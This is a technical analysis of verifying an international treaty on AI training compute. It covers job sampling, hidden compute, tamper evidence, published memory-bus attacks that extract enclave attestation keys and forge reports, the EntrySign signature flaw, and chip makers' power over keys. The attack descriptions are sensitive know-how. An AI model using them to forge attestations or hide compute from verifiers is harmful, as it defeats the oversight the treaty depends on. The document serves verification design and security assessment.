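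The timing of detection matters as well. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, an adversary that is caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. A treaty is closer to the weaker version, because a state that has secretly trained a model can keep copies of it after the verifier finds out. The penalty then has to outweigh the value of what the state keeps. If the verifier interrupts the training run halfway, the gain is smaller and a milder penalty may be enough.

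### How many jobs must the verifier check?

The verifier could draw jobs at random from the prover's log and run them again. Let f be the share of logged jobs that break the rules, d the chance that the verifier recognises a violation when it samples one, and n the number of samples. A single sample exposes a violation with probability fd, because the verifier has to draw an illicit job and then recognise it. It fails to do so with probability 1 − fd. If the samples are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the verifier finds at least one violation with probability

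1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

Suppose one job in 1,000 breaks the rules and the verifier checks 3,000 jobs. The table gives the results for three values of d, along with the penalty Cankaya's condition would then require.

| Chance of recognising a sampled violation (d) | Chance of finding at least one | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | More than 1.05 times the gain |
| 0.1 | 26% | More than 3.9 times the gain |
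| 0 | 0% | No penalty is large enough |

If the check is reliable, a small sample can be enough to catch tampering. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to audit AI companies, gives a similar example. If a company tampers with 100 of the 1,000 blocks in a computation and the customer checks only ten, the customer has about a 65 per cent chance of finding the tampering, assuming it recognises every altered block it checks (d = 1).

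Some checks are much less reliable. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a challenger reran steps of an AI workflow whose output naturally varied from run to run, and accepted a record if it was close enough to the new outputs. When a dishonest recorder gave confident but wrong answers to the right questions, the challenger detected 3 of 29 fabrications with one rerun and 2 of 29 with five. With more reruns, the challenger could measure the distance between the false answer and the genuine ones more precisely, but that distance was already below the acceptance limit. These are small numbers from one kind of workflow, so they do not give a value of d for a data centre.

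When d is 0.1, the verifier could, by the formula, restore the 95 per cent chance of detection by checking about 30,000 jobs instead of 3,000. But the formula assumes that each illicit job has an independent chance of exposure. A prover that has rehearsed one method of forgery will probably use it every time, so the method will pass either every check or none. If the verifier's check has a 10 per cent chance of working against that method, the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many jobs the verifier samples.

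A forged attestation could reduce d to zero. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle sign a valid report of any measurement without having the chip. A verifier that relies on the signature alone will accept every such forgery, so it needs evidence that does not depend on the key to catch the prover.

### Telling a malfunction from a violation

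When a check fails, the verifier may not know why. Cankaya gives the example of a hash that does not match. The prover may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. A server running enclaves can also fail attestation for an innocent reason, such as a missed firmware update.

If the verifier excuses failures too readily, a cheating state can pass off violations as faults, but the treaty will soon collapse if every fault is treated as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

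Faults can hide a small violation. Suppose that one honest job in 1,000 fails to reproduce. In 3,000 samples, the verifier should expect about three failures from an honest prover, and a prover that cheats in one job in 1,000 would add about three more. But an honest prover would also produce six or more failures by chance in about one audit in twelve. With 30,000 samples, the verifier should expect about 30 failures from an honest prover and 60 from a cheating one, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The verifier has to know the normal failure rate to use this method, and a prover could inflate that rate by running faulty machines while the two sides tested the system.

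*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that AI chips perform many low-precision calculations in parallel, so the same job can produce slightly different outputs even when no one is cheating. A cheating prover can blame discrepancies on this noise or hide messages in it. Statistical tests can limit how much data the prover smuggles out this way, but they cannot stop it entirely.

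The alternative is to reproduce the output exactly. Most factors that affect it stay fixed while a model is running, including the hardware, the software versions, the weights and the way the work is divided among GPUs. The main exception is the batch size, the number of requests processed together, which changes with demand. If the prover recorded all these conditions and the verifier could recreate them, ordinary noise would no longer explain a mismatch, though a hardware fault still could.

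Cankaya recommends testing the system before the treaty takes effect, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides should also agree on how to investigate a failure, with the prover disclosing more at each stage until they can tell whether the cause was a fault or deliberate cheating. A prover that has handed over the hash of a record and then cannot produce the record has failed the check outright, whereas a rerun with a different result only calls for investigation. Cankaya does not specify what that investigation should involve, treating it as a partly political question.

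These doubts weaken deterrence. Suppose the verifier finds 95 per cent of violations but can convince other governments that the cheating was deliberate in only half of those cases. To deter cheating, the penalty then has to exceed 2.1 times the gain from it, compared with 1.05 times if every finding were convincing.

### What a sound enclave leaves uncounted

Even if nobody could break the enclave or forge its reports, sampling would also miss any job that the prover did not log, because the verifier draws its samples from the log. The prover could run such a job in a second virtual machine, on a GPU that it reports as idle, or on the same GPU after shutting the enclave down.

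In the example, 100 hidden GPUs (1 per cent of the total), each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the estimate very rough. At half speed, the GPUs would take 231 days. The whole data centre could do the same work at full speed in about 28 hours.

On the same figures, the threshold corresponds to about 278,000 GPU-hours, and the data centre has 87.6 million available each year. To rule out a forbidden run within a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3 per cent of them, the equivalent of 32 GPUs running all year. If the prover could combine hidden work from ten such data centres, the margin at each would fall to about three GPUs in 10,000. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that secretly breaks a treaty to spread its training across sites in this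 way, and they warn that the verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The general method is called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the verifier checks the entries, and the prover shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. An enclave can make individual entries more reliable, but the verifier still has to detect hours that the prover left out or overstated. If the prover reports 100 hours for a job that took 99, rerunning the job will still produce the correct output. To discover the missing hour, the verifier would need to measure the running time on the same kind of hardware, with an error well below 1 per cent.

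A prover could hide work from a power meter, even though every operation uses electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the problem under assumptions that favour the verifier: the meter is exact, nobody can forge its readings, and the declared work really took place. The verifier still sees only the total power, which depends on the relation between energy and operations, the number of operations per second and the machine's overhead. The prover controls all three. It could, for instance, choose number formats and clock speeds that make the declared work use less energy than the verifier expects, then use the difference for hidden work without changing the total.

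Software may also be able to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and processor activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring alone raises false alarms.

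Several weak signals may work better together, and Gloria Z suggests adding random challenges to them. For example, the verifier could require a GPU to quickly calculate something from the model weights that should be in its memory. If the prover had replaced those weights with another model's, the GPU could not answer in time. A cheating prover would then have to keep a false account consistent across every signal. Gloria Z still lists completeness among the problems with no settled design.

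### Would tamper evidence be enough?

For the hardware itself, Ansari argues that treaty designers should ask for less than perfect protection. A computer engineer at the University of Chester, Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial companies want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly alter firmware or disguise their workloads, and existing features such as signed firmware can in principle stop them.
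- Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack the chip physically, for instance by measuring its power use to extract a key or disturbing its voltage so that a check goes wrong.
- Nation states have specialised laboratories that can open a chip, probe its circuits and edit them with a beam of ions.

Against companies and non-state groups, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, Ansari proposes tamper-evident hardware, which need not stop an attack as long as inspectors can later find signs of it. They could examine the equipment, cut open sample chips or look for inconsistencies in a register of chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency accounts for the material at declared sites and uses inspections, remote surveillance, environmental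 samples and satellite images.

The proposal is suited for use against a covert adversary, which fears being caught more than failing. Ansari also argues that laboratory attacks do not scale, because even a powerful state could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Tamper evidence can expose many other forms of cheating, because inspectors can notice a missing GPU, a broken seal or an extra cable.

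A copied key is harder to detect than diverted uranium, which leaves a shortage that an inspector can discover. Copying a chip's attestation key leaves the original in place and the chip working as before. Ansari acknowledges that a state can also copy model weights without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material, but does not extend the point to keys. Some ways of extracting a key damage the chip and would leave marks. Others, such as measuring the chip's power use or temporarily fitting a device to its memory connection, may leave none on the chip. If an attack leaves no marks on the chip, d is zero for any later inspection of it, and inspecting more chips does not help.

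Seals and cameras around the server could still reveal that someone had worked on it, but only after the verifier installs them. By then, the prover may have owned the chips for years. Gloria Z lists advance physical access to data centres among a state's likely advantages. The verifier might therefore seal a server after the prover had already copied the key from its chip.

The argument about scale is also weaker than it looks, because the prover does not need thousands of keys to cheat. In the worked example, 100 hidden GPUs reach the threshold in four months. If the verifier ties every report to a particular chip, the prover would need about 100 keys to make those GPUs appear busy with approved work. An OC5 budget of $1 billion would allow $10 million for each key. If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, as WhatsApp's app originally did, a single key may be enough. A register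 would expose a key that signed conflicting reports from two places, but the prover could avoid this by never letting the original chip send its own reports.

Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states. A back door planted during a chip's design, production or packaging can affect an entire production run. Tamper evidence does little against this because nobody alters the chip after it leaves the factory. Comparing it with another chip from the same run would not help, since both would have the flaw. Cankaya cites researchers who created a hidden flaw by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The change left the chip's layout intact and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

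Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for equipment that inspectors can count, seal and watch, but not for a secret that the prover can copy. Cankaya would use seals and signing keys only as extra layers of defence, and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the verification equipment. Tamper-responding hardware addresses copying more directly by erasing the key when it detects an intrusion. Ansari describes one such proposal, FlexHEG, whose designers concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. An attack that reads the key without triggering the hardware's sensors would still succeed.

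## How well do enclaves hold when their owner attacks the hardware?

A state that copied the attestation key from one of its own processors could forge the evidence its treaty partner relies on. University researchers have copied such keys, and have read and altered the memory of running enclaves, with equipment costing between about $10 and $1,000. Most of these attacks target the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its separate memory modules, and the prover owns that wiring in the example data centre.

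### From $170,000 to $10

Attacks on the memory bus once looked expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the bus could learn an enclave's secrets from the memory addresses it used, which the processor did not encrypt. The paper on a later attack, TEE.fail, cites this work as putting the equipment cost at around $170,000.

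The BadRAM attack, which researchers disclosed in late 2024, needed $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Each memory module has a chip that reports the module's size to the processor. The researchers made this chip report twice the true size, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, this let a hostile host bypass the processor's checks on who may use each page of memory. The host could then tamper with encrypted memory or restore its old contents, and CyberInsider reports that an altered virtual machine could still pass attestation. *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed* notes that some modules leave this chip unlocked, in which case software alone may be enough.

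Intel's newer enclaves fared better. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' own account, reports that TDX and the server version of SGX already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up, although heise online's *BadRAM* lists SGX and TDX among the targets. AMD later released firmware with a similar check.

Battering RAM followed in September 2025 and got past the start-up checks. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects addresses. KU Leuven says it costs less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that the method lets an attacker freely read and write SGX memory, and that it can reach SGX attestation keys. AMD acknowledges that SEV-SNP virtual machines could lose both confidentiality and integrity. The interposer works only with DDR4,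 an older generation of server memory.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap at about the same time. Their interposer costs less than $1,000 and records the encrypted traffic without altering it. They used it to extract an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel says both WireTap and Battering RAM target its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4.

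The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an interposer that a hobbyist could build from secondhand parts, again for less than $1,000. The team used it on a fifth-generation Xeon server to extract the Provisioning Certification Key, which the server uses to certify its own attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The server had every security update and the status "UpToDate", which Intel's system gives to fully trusted machines.

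On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, the same team extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop an attacker from reading the encrypted data on the memory bus. The team does not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. AMD handles that key in a separate security processor, while Intel's enclaves handle theirs in main memory.

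*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on that security processor in EPYC Milan, an AMD server generation from 2021. The attack runs the attacker's own code on the security processor and reads out the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The seed is more useful to an attacker than any single key because the chip derives a new key from it after each firmware update.

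| Attack | Enclaves tested | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | What they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP; Intel SGX and TDX | Memory module and host software; sometimes software alone | About $10 | Altered and replayed memory; false attestation on AMD | TDX and server SGX had countermeasures |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Motherboard and host software | About $50 | Access to read and write enclave memory | Nothing on DDR5 |
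| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Memory slot and host software | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | No change to memory; nothing on DDR5 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | Memory slot and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for a server; a program's signing key on AMD | AMD's attestation key; any key or memory of a GPU |
| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | None | The seed for a chip's attestation keys | Shown on one processor generation |

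### Equal data, equal ciphertext

WireTap and TEE.fail read secrets without breaking the encryption itself. They exploit the way current server processors apply it. Write the encryption of one 16-byte block as

C = E(K, a, P),

where K is the memory key, a is the block's address, P is the data and C is the ciphertext on the bus. K stays the same until the server restarts. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the bus therefore carries the same ciphertext twice. Someone who watches the bus can see that a value has returned, even without knowing what it is.

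This reveals almost nothing about random data, because a 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values. But a block that holds either "yes" or "no" has only two possible values, and an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can recognise it from then on. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) compares the method to a codebook and warns that a physical attacker can build a dictionary for each address.

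A cryptographic program can leak its key when equal values produce equal ciphertexts, because while computing a signature it handles a limited set of intermediate values in an order that depends on the key. Programmers already write such code so that its timing reveals nothing, but that does not prevent this leak.

The write counters in early SGX processors prevented this as well as replay. With a counter n, the encryption was in effect C = E(K, a, n, P), so equal data gave different ciphertexts. Intel lost both protections when it removed the counters.

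According to the WireTap researchers, their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity (The Hacker News, 2025). Treaty verification needs both properties, because losing confidentiality exposes the key that signs the evidence, and losing integrity lets the prover change the evidence before the enclave signs it.

### Why an update does not cure it

AMD could counter BadRAM with firmware because firmware can check for a false memory size when the server starts. An interposer that stays inactive until after startup passes this check. The weakness it exploits is in the encryption engine, which is part of the processor's circuitry. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change that engine on current processors.

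Intel offers an optional mode that stores a 28-bit authentication code with each 64-byte line of memory, so a forger has about a 1 in 268 million chance of guessing the code. Intel says the mode gives additional protection against Battering RAM, but according to its own table of security properties, the mode provides only partial integrity against physical attacks and still no protection against replay. Confidentiality is no better than in the standard mode, so an attacker with a passive interposer can still see repeated ciphertexts. The code also takes up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

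Programmers can protect particular secrets by mixing random values into the data and changing them at every write, as Intel suggests. With r random bits, each value can appear as any of 2ʳ ciphertexts, so eight bits give 256. Adding random bits once without changing them later only enlarges the attacker's dictionary of ciphertexts. Changing them at every write might suit a small program that handles keys, such as the Intel enclave that TEE.fail attacked, but it would be hard to do for a whole operating system and an AI model.

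Even if Intel protected its own signing enclave perfectly, the programs running beside it would still be exposed. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps a master key inside the SGX enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. They read a private key directly from one node's enclave, without attacking the attestation system, and this gave them the master key for the entire network. A treaty verifier would repeat Secret's mistake if it encrypted its test questions to a key shared by all 1,250 enclaves in the example, because an attacker who compromised one server could then read the questions.

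*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that a real fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption engine, and that waiting for one is unrealistic as of 2026. Sakurai works for Acompany, which has a confidential computing laboratory, and proposes a workaround that would compete with such a fix. But Chuang and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They say that combining large memories with the older guarantees needs more research, and they expect attacks on the bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

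### What a stolen key can sign

With Intel's certification key from one server, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys. They could then use a computer with no enclave to sign an SGX or TDX report of any measurement.

If a server at the example data centre is secretly training a forbidden model and the verifier sends it a nonce, a small program on the server can put the nonce, the approved program's hash and the latest firmware versions into a report and sign it. The signature leads back to Intel's root key through genuine certificates, and the nonce and hash both match, so every step of the check succeeds even though the approved program never ran. Requiring the latest updates would not exclude the server, because the published extraction worked on a fully updated machine.

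The log would be no more trustworthy than the attestation, because a prover with the key could write the entries itself. The prover would still have to supply outputs that match a rerun, so it would need to compute them on another machine. Rerunning jobs therefore limits how much work the prover can invent.

One commercial system already resembles the treaty case, because the owner of the hardware is a potential attacker. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to let people trade through servers whose operators might profit from seeing their transactions early. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could read the system's secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month, far more than the attack equipment costs.

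### How a processor's key undermined the GPU's attestation

The TEE.fail attack defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers, as a report in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier 2025) says. The report's wording obscures the fact that the researchers achieved this without breaking NVIDIA's hardware.

Asad and Grunseid describe an arrangement in which a verifier checks the GPU's report together with a TDX report from the processor. The GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The verifier relies on code in the processor's enclave to know that this GPU serves this virtual machine and that the software keeps its data inside the protected area.

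A forged TDX report removes that link. Chuang and colleagues took an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They tried this on a host for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both built with Dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran with no enclave protection.

In the example, the 100 GPUs needed for a forbidden training run would fill 13 eight-GPU servers. If the verifier registered only processors, the prover would need 13 processor keys, which it could extract one after another with the same equipment. Genuine GPUs elsewhere could supply the GPU reports. If the verifier also recorded which GPU belongs in which server, forgery would be harder because the prover would need reports from those particular GPUs. The experiment did not test whether a GPU can supply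 valid reports at the verifier's chosen times and do forbidden work the rest of the time.

### What revocation can do

Sakurai explains that a thief who steals a chip's attestation key can forge reports from that chip but cannot impersonate others, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip. Once someone discovers the theft, the maker can revoke the certificate, and every verifier that checks the revocation list will reject the chip's reports.

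Discovering that a key has been extracted is the difficult part under a treaty, because a state that has extracted one has every reason to keep quiet, while academic researchers report what they find. Even after a report reaches the maker, Sakurai warns, revocation may take time, and the WhatsApp auditors found AMD still certifying chips whose keys had leaked. A verifier could act faster by keeping its own list of accepted chips and removing any it suspects.

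Revocation also does little about the other servers, because the prover can repeat the extraction on the next one and there is no repaired firmware version for the verifier to demand. Revoking the whole processor generation would disqualify honest servers along with dishonest ones. The verifier also cannot tell from the signatures when the extraction took place, so even after revocation it would have to doubt every report the chip had ever signed, unless other records supported it.

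### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings, but both said that the attacks fall outside the protection they promise. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers but no integrity or replay protection. Intel says it stated this in 2021, and it did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Its notice on *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but does not change Intel's position.

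AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers compromised encrypted data at runtime and announces no mitigation. AMD had responded the same way to Battering RAM a month earlier. NVIDIA's threat model likewise excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but that term poorly describes an attack using a device that a hobbyist can make from secondhand parts.

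The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, includes monitoring a data bus in its threat model. WireTap and TEE.fail both do this, so they arguably fall within the consortium's scope, although these replies from its members treat them as out of scope.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is still defensible for a guarded cloud. The 2026 primer *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the cloud company usually both owns the building and runs the hypervisor, and that the threat model trusts it as the building's owner but not as the hypervisor's operator. A cloud customer can accept this, but a treaty verifier cannot, because the prover fills both roles and has a reason to cheat in either.

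Intel's advice leads to the same difficulty. Intel tells customers to consider how well a machine is physically protected, and suggests that owners identify which machines they control. Sakurai's proposal builds on this by having an organisation sign the identities of its own chips, so that a remote user can confirm that a server belongs to that organisation and not to an attacker with an interposer. The check adds about five milliseconds. But the proposal does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and it makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. This is little help to a treaty verifier, who already knows who owns the data centre and suspects that owner of attacking the hardware.

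The makers accept responsibility for many software attacks, which is why AMD patched BadRAM. They accept only partial responsibility for side channels. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed with TDXRay that a hostile host can infer private data from a TDX virtual machine by observing shared parts of the processor, such as the cache. Intel replied in its notice *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, attacked the integrity of SEV-SNP from software by exploiting a component of AMD's Zen processors. These flaws are less serious for a treaty verifier than the physical ones, because the verifier can demand current firmware and check the approved program for leaks. The prover could still exploit an unpatched flaw that it found first.

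### How far the evidence reaches

The researchers worked on machines they controlled. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* says that both DDR4 attacks assume full access to the server's hardware and software. According to the report that Schneier quotes, TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. These requirements are real obstacles for a thief in a cloud company's building, but a prover installs the kernel itself and can open the server whenever it likes, unless the verifier has guards or cameras on site.

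These costs cover the equipment but not the researchers' skill or the months of preparation, though a state would have both. An OC5 budget would allow $10 million per key for 100 keys, which is 10,000 times the cost of $1,000 equipment.

Some claims of stolen keys are weaker than TEE.fail's. In August 2024 a researcher announced that he had extracted root keys from Intel's SGX. Intel (2024) replied that the systems were outdated and badly configured, and that the attack used flaws it had already fixed, some dating back to 2017. A verifier could have excluded such machines by checking their firmware versions.

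None of these experiments attacked the GPU's own memory. It sits in the same package as the GPU, so there is no slot for an interposer, and an attacker would have to open the package or find another way in. Sources disagree over whether NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts this memory. *CloakLM* (2026) agrees with Yin and Wang that it does not, on the grounds that encryption would slow every access too much. If they are right, a model's weights are stored there unencrypted, behind access controls that a direct connection to the memory could bypass.

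The lack of a published attack on this memory is weak evidence that it is safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says NVIDIA discloses too little for outsiders to judge whether its design would withstand various attacks. A prover may not need to attack the GPU, since TEE.fail got past the GPU's attestation through the CPU.

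## Can rival states rely on a chip maker's keys?

A prover can forge attestations by extracting keys from its own chips. The chip maker can forge them more easily, because it signs the certificates that verifiers rely on to trust those keys. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so in a treaty between the United States and China the danger depends on which state is the prover. If the United States is the prover, its government has legal power over every maker that China relies on as verifier. If China is the prover and runs American chips, the US government might get a maker to open the enclaves and expose China's models. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for treaty enclaves.

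### From the root certificate to the signed report

Each maker has a key hierarchy, the chain of keys and certificates that connects its root key to the key that signs an attestation. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* describes two intermediate authorities below Intel's root, one for servers with several processors and one for servers with a single processor. These authorities issue a certificate for each server's Provisioning Certification Key, which in turn certifies the server's attestation keys. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a key of this type. Intel also signs, under a separate certificate, the data a verifier uses to check which firmware versions are current. The same Intel services support both SGX and TDX.

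These keys are built on two secrets in the processor's fuses, tiny elements that the factory can write only once. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older documents say that Intel generates one secret, the Root Provisioning Key, for each processor, burns it in and stores a copy in a secure device. Intel says on a support page that it erases the other, the Root Seal Key, but customers cannot confirm that it keeps no copy. If the certification key depends on both secrets, as heise online writes, Intel's stored copy of the Root Provisioning Key would not be enough to reproduce it. But Intel no longer publishes documentation on the provisioning key, so a treaty partner could not check this in Intel's documents.

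AMD has a separate root key for each main processor generation, with a certificate valid for 25 years, according to its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). An intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip. The chip's own key depends on secrets that AMD stores in the chip's fuses, according to the guide *Cryptographic Keys*. It also depends on the chip's firmware versions, so outdated firmware should not be able to sign as if it were current.

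AMD creates each chip certificate on request, and it will issue one for a firmware version that does not exist yet. To do this, AMD must be able to calculate from its own records the public key that the chip will have after the update. It can probably calculate the private key too. This isn't explicit in the specification, but it is hard to see how else the service could work.

In one case, AMD openly supplies the private key. Cloud companies can use an alternative signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which comes from an AMD server instead of from the chip's secrets, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the certificate names the cloud company and not the chip. This suits a company that moves customers between machines, but anyone who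 stole one key could sign reports for the company's whole fleet on that processor generation and firmware version. A treaty verifier should refuse reports signed with this kind of key.

Gloria Z explains that each NVIDIA H100 chip generates an attestation key from its own identity, and that a component on the chip measures the firmware. NVIDIA burns the identity key into the chip's fuses during manufacture and certifies it. NVIDIA also signs the reference values that a verifier compares with the firmware measurements.

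| | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the chip's key | Secrets in fuses, at least one generated by Intel | Secrets in fuses plus firmware versions; for the cloud version, AMD's server | Identity key in fuses |
| Does the maker keep a copy of the secrets? | Of one root secret, according to older documents | Probably, since AMD can calculate future public keys | A verifier has no way to confirm that it does not |
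| Who certifies the key? | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Who can revoke the certificate? | Intel | AMD, apparently only for a whole product line | NVIDIA |
| Who signs the firmware? | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |

Verifiers can at least use their own computers to check attestation reports. *Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel® SGX* (Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues) describes tools that let other organisations build their own attestation service. A verifier could then inspect a data centre without telling Intel when or where. The verifier would still have to get certificates, revocation lists and firmware version data from Intel.

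AMD does not seem able to revoke a single chip's certificate through its revocation list. Such lists normally identify a certificate by its serial number, and AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. AMD can use the list to revoke an intermediate key, but this would also revoke every chip that the key has certified. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a chip it suspects, but a prover that had already downloaded a certificate could use it for up to seven years. The verifier would therefore need its own list of accepted chips.

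### What a maker could sign

In the simplest fraud, the chip maker generates a key on an ordinary computer, signs a certificate for it and gives both to the prover. The prover can then forge reports without an enclave, just as it could with a stolen key.

A register of chips would make this harder. An AMD chip should have exactly one key for each combination of firmware versions, so two certificates with different keys for the same chip and versions would prove that something was wrong. The maker could still get around this check by inventing chips before the verifier compiles the register, or by giving the prover a copy of a real chip's key, which works as long as the real chip produces no attestation reports.

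A maker could also sign altered firmware. AMD's certificates identify firmware by version numbers, so if AMD altered the firmware for one data centre and gave it an ordinary version number, the certificate would look the same as those from other data centres. NVIDIA's GPUs report measurements of their firmware, which should reveal the alteration. But NVIDIA could sign a reference value that matches the altered firmware, or alter the component that takes the measurement.

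Publishing the source code helps a little because outside experts can search it for mistakes. AMD released the code of its SEV-SNP firmware for the Genoa server generation in August 2023, as *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) notes. But a verifier would also need to confirm that the signed file on the server came from that code, and the release does not include the microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions.

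The maker can also obstruct an honest prover. During a political dispute, a government could order the maker to revoke certificates or declare the other side's firmware out of date. The affected state would notice immediately, but it could no longer produce the evidence that the treaty requires.

### How AMD's signature check failed

The signature check on AMD's microcode failed even though nobody had stolen AMD's signing key. Zen processors are supposed to load a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that the processor's built-in loader checked signatures improperly. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a SEV-SNP virtual machine. Five Google researchers found the flaw, known as EntrySign or CVE-2024-56161.

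A signature normally covers a short digest of a file, so the digest must be nearly impossible to reproduce with a different file. AMD calculated it with AES-CMAC, a method designed for parties who share a secret key. The method works through the file in blocks, and each step is essentially

xᵢ = E(K, xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ),

where K is the key, E is encryption, mᵢ is the current block, xᵢ is the running result and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The digest is the result after the last block. Anyone who knows K can also decrypt, and can therefore work backwards from a desired digest. An attacker can write new microcode, leave one block j free, find the value xⱼ that leads to the original digest, and fill the block with

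mⱼ = D(K, xⱼ) ⊕ xⱼ₋₁,

where D is decryption. AMD's genuine signature on the old file then fits the new one.

The attacker learned K easily. TechSpot reports that AMD had used an example key from public documentation by NIST, the US standards agency, since the first Zen generation, whose server processors went on sale in 2017.

AMD released fixes for four server generations in December 2024, before it disclosed the flaw, but did not list the Zen 5 generation as affected until April 2025. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer, because an operating system update is not enough. An enclave's attestation report shows whether the fix is in place, so a verifier can reject servers without it.

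Installing the update does not show how a server behaved beforehand. A state laboratory could have found the flaw years before Google did and kept it secret, although AMD mentions no attacks in its bulletin. Nothing suggests that AMD introduced the flaw on purpose, but a planted flaw could look exactly like this one, and a maker helping its government could pass it off as carelessness.

### What governments have done with suppliers

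Governments have secretly controlled a supplier of security equipment before. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The agencies weakened the machines so they could read customer governments' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that foreign intelligence services had owned the company. Crypto AG sold to more than 100 governments, and Swiss neutrality was part of its appeal, so choosing a chip maker from a neutral country would not by itself make a treaty safe.

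Governments have also tried to compel companies openly. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government withdrew its demand the next month after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court decided whether the government could force a company to sign software. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A demand that a chip maker sign altered firmware would be similar to the one Apple received, though neither example concerns an enclave.

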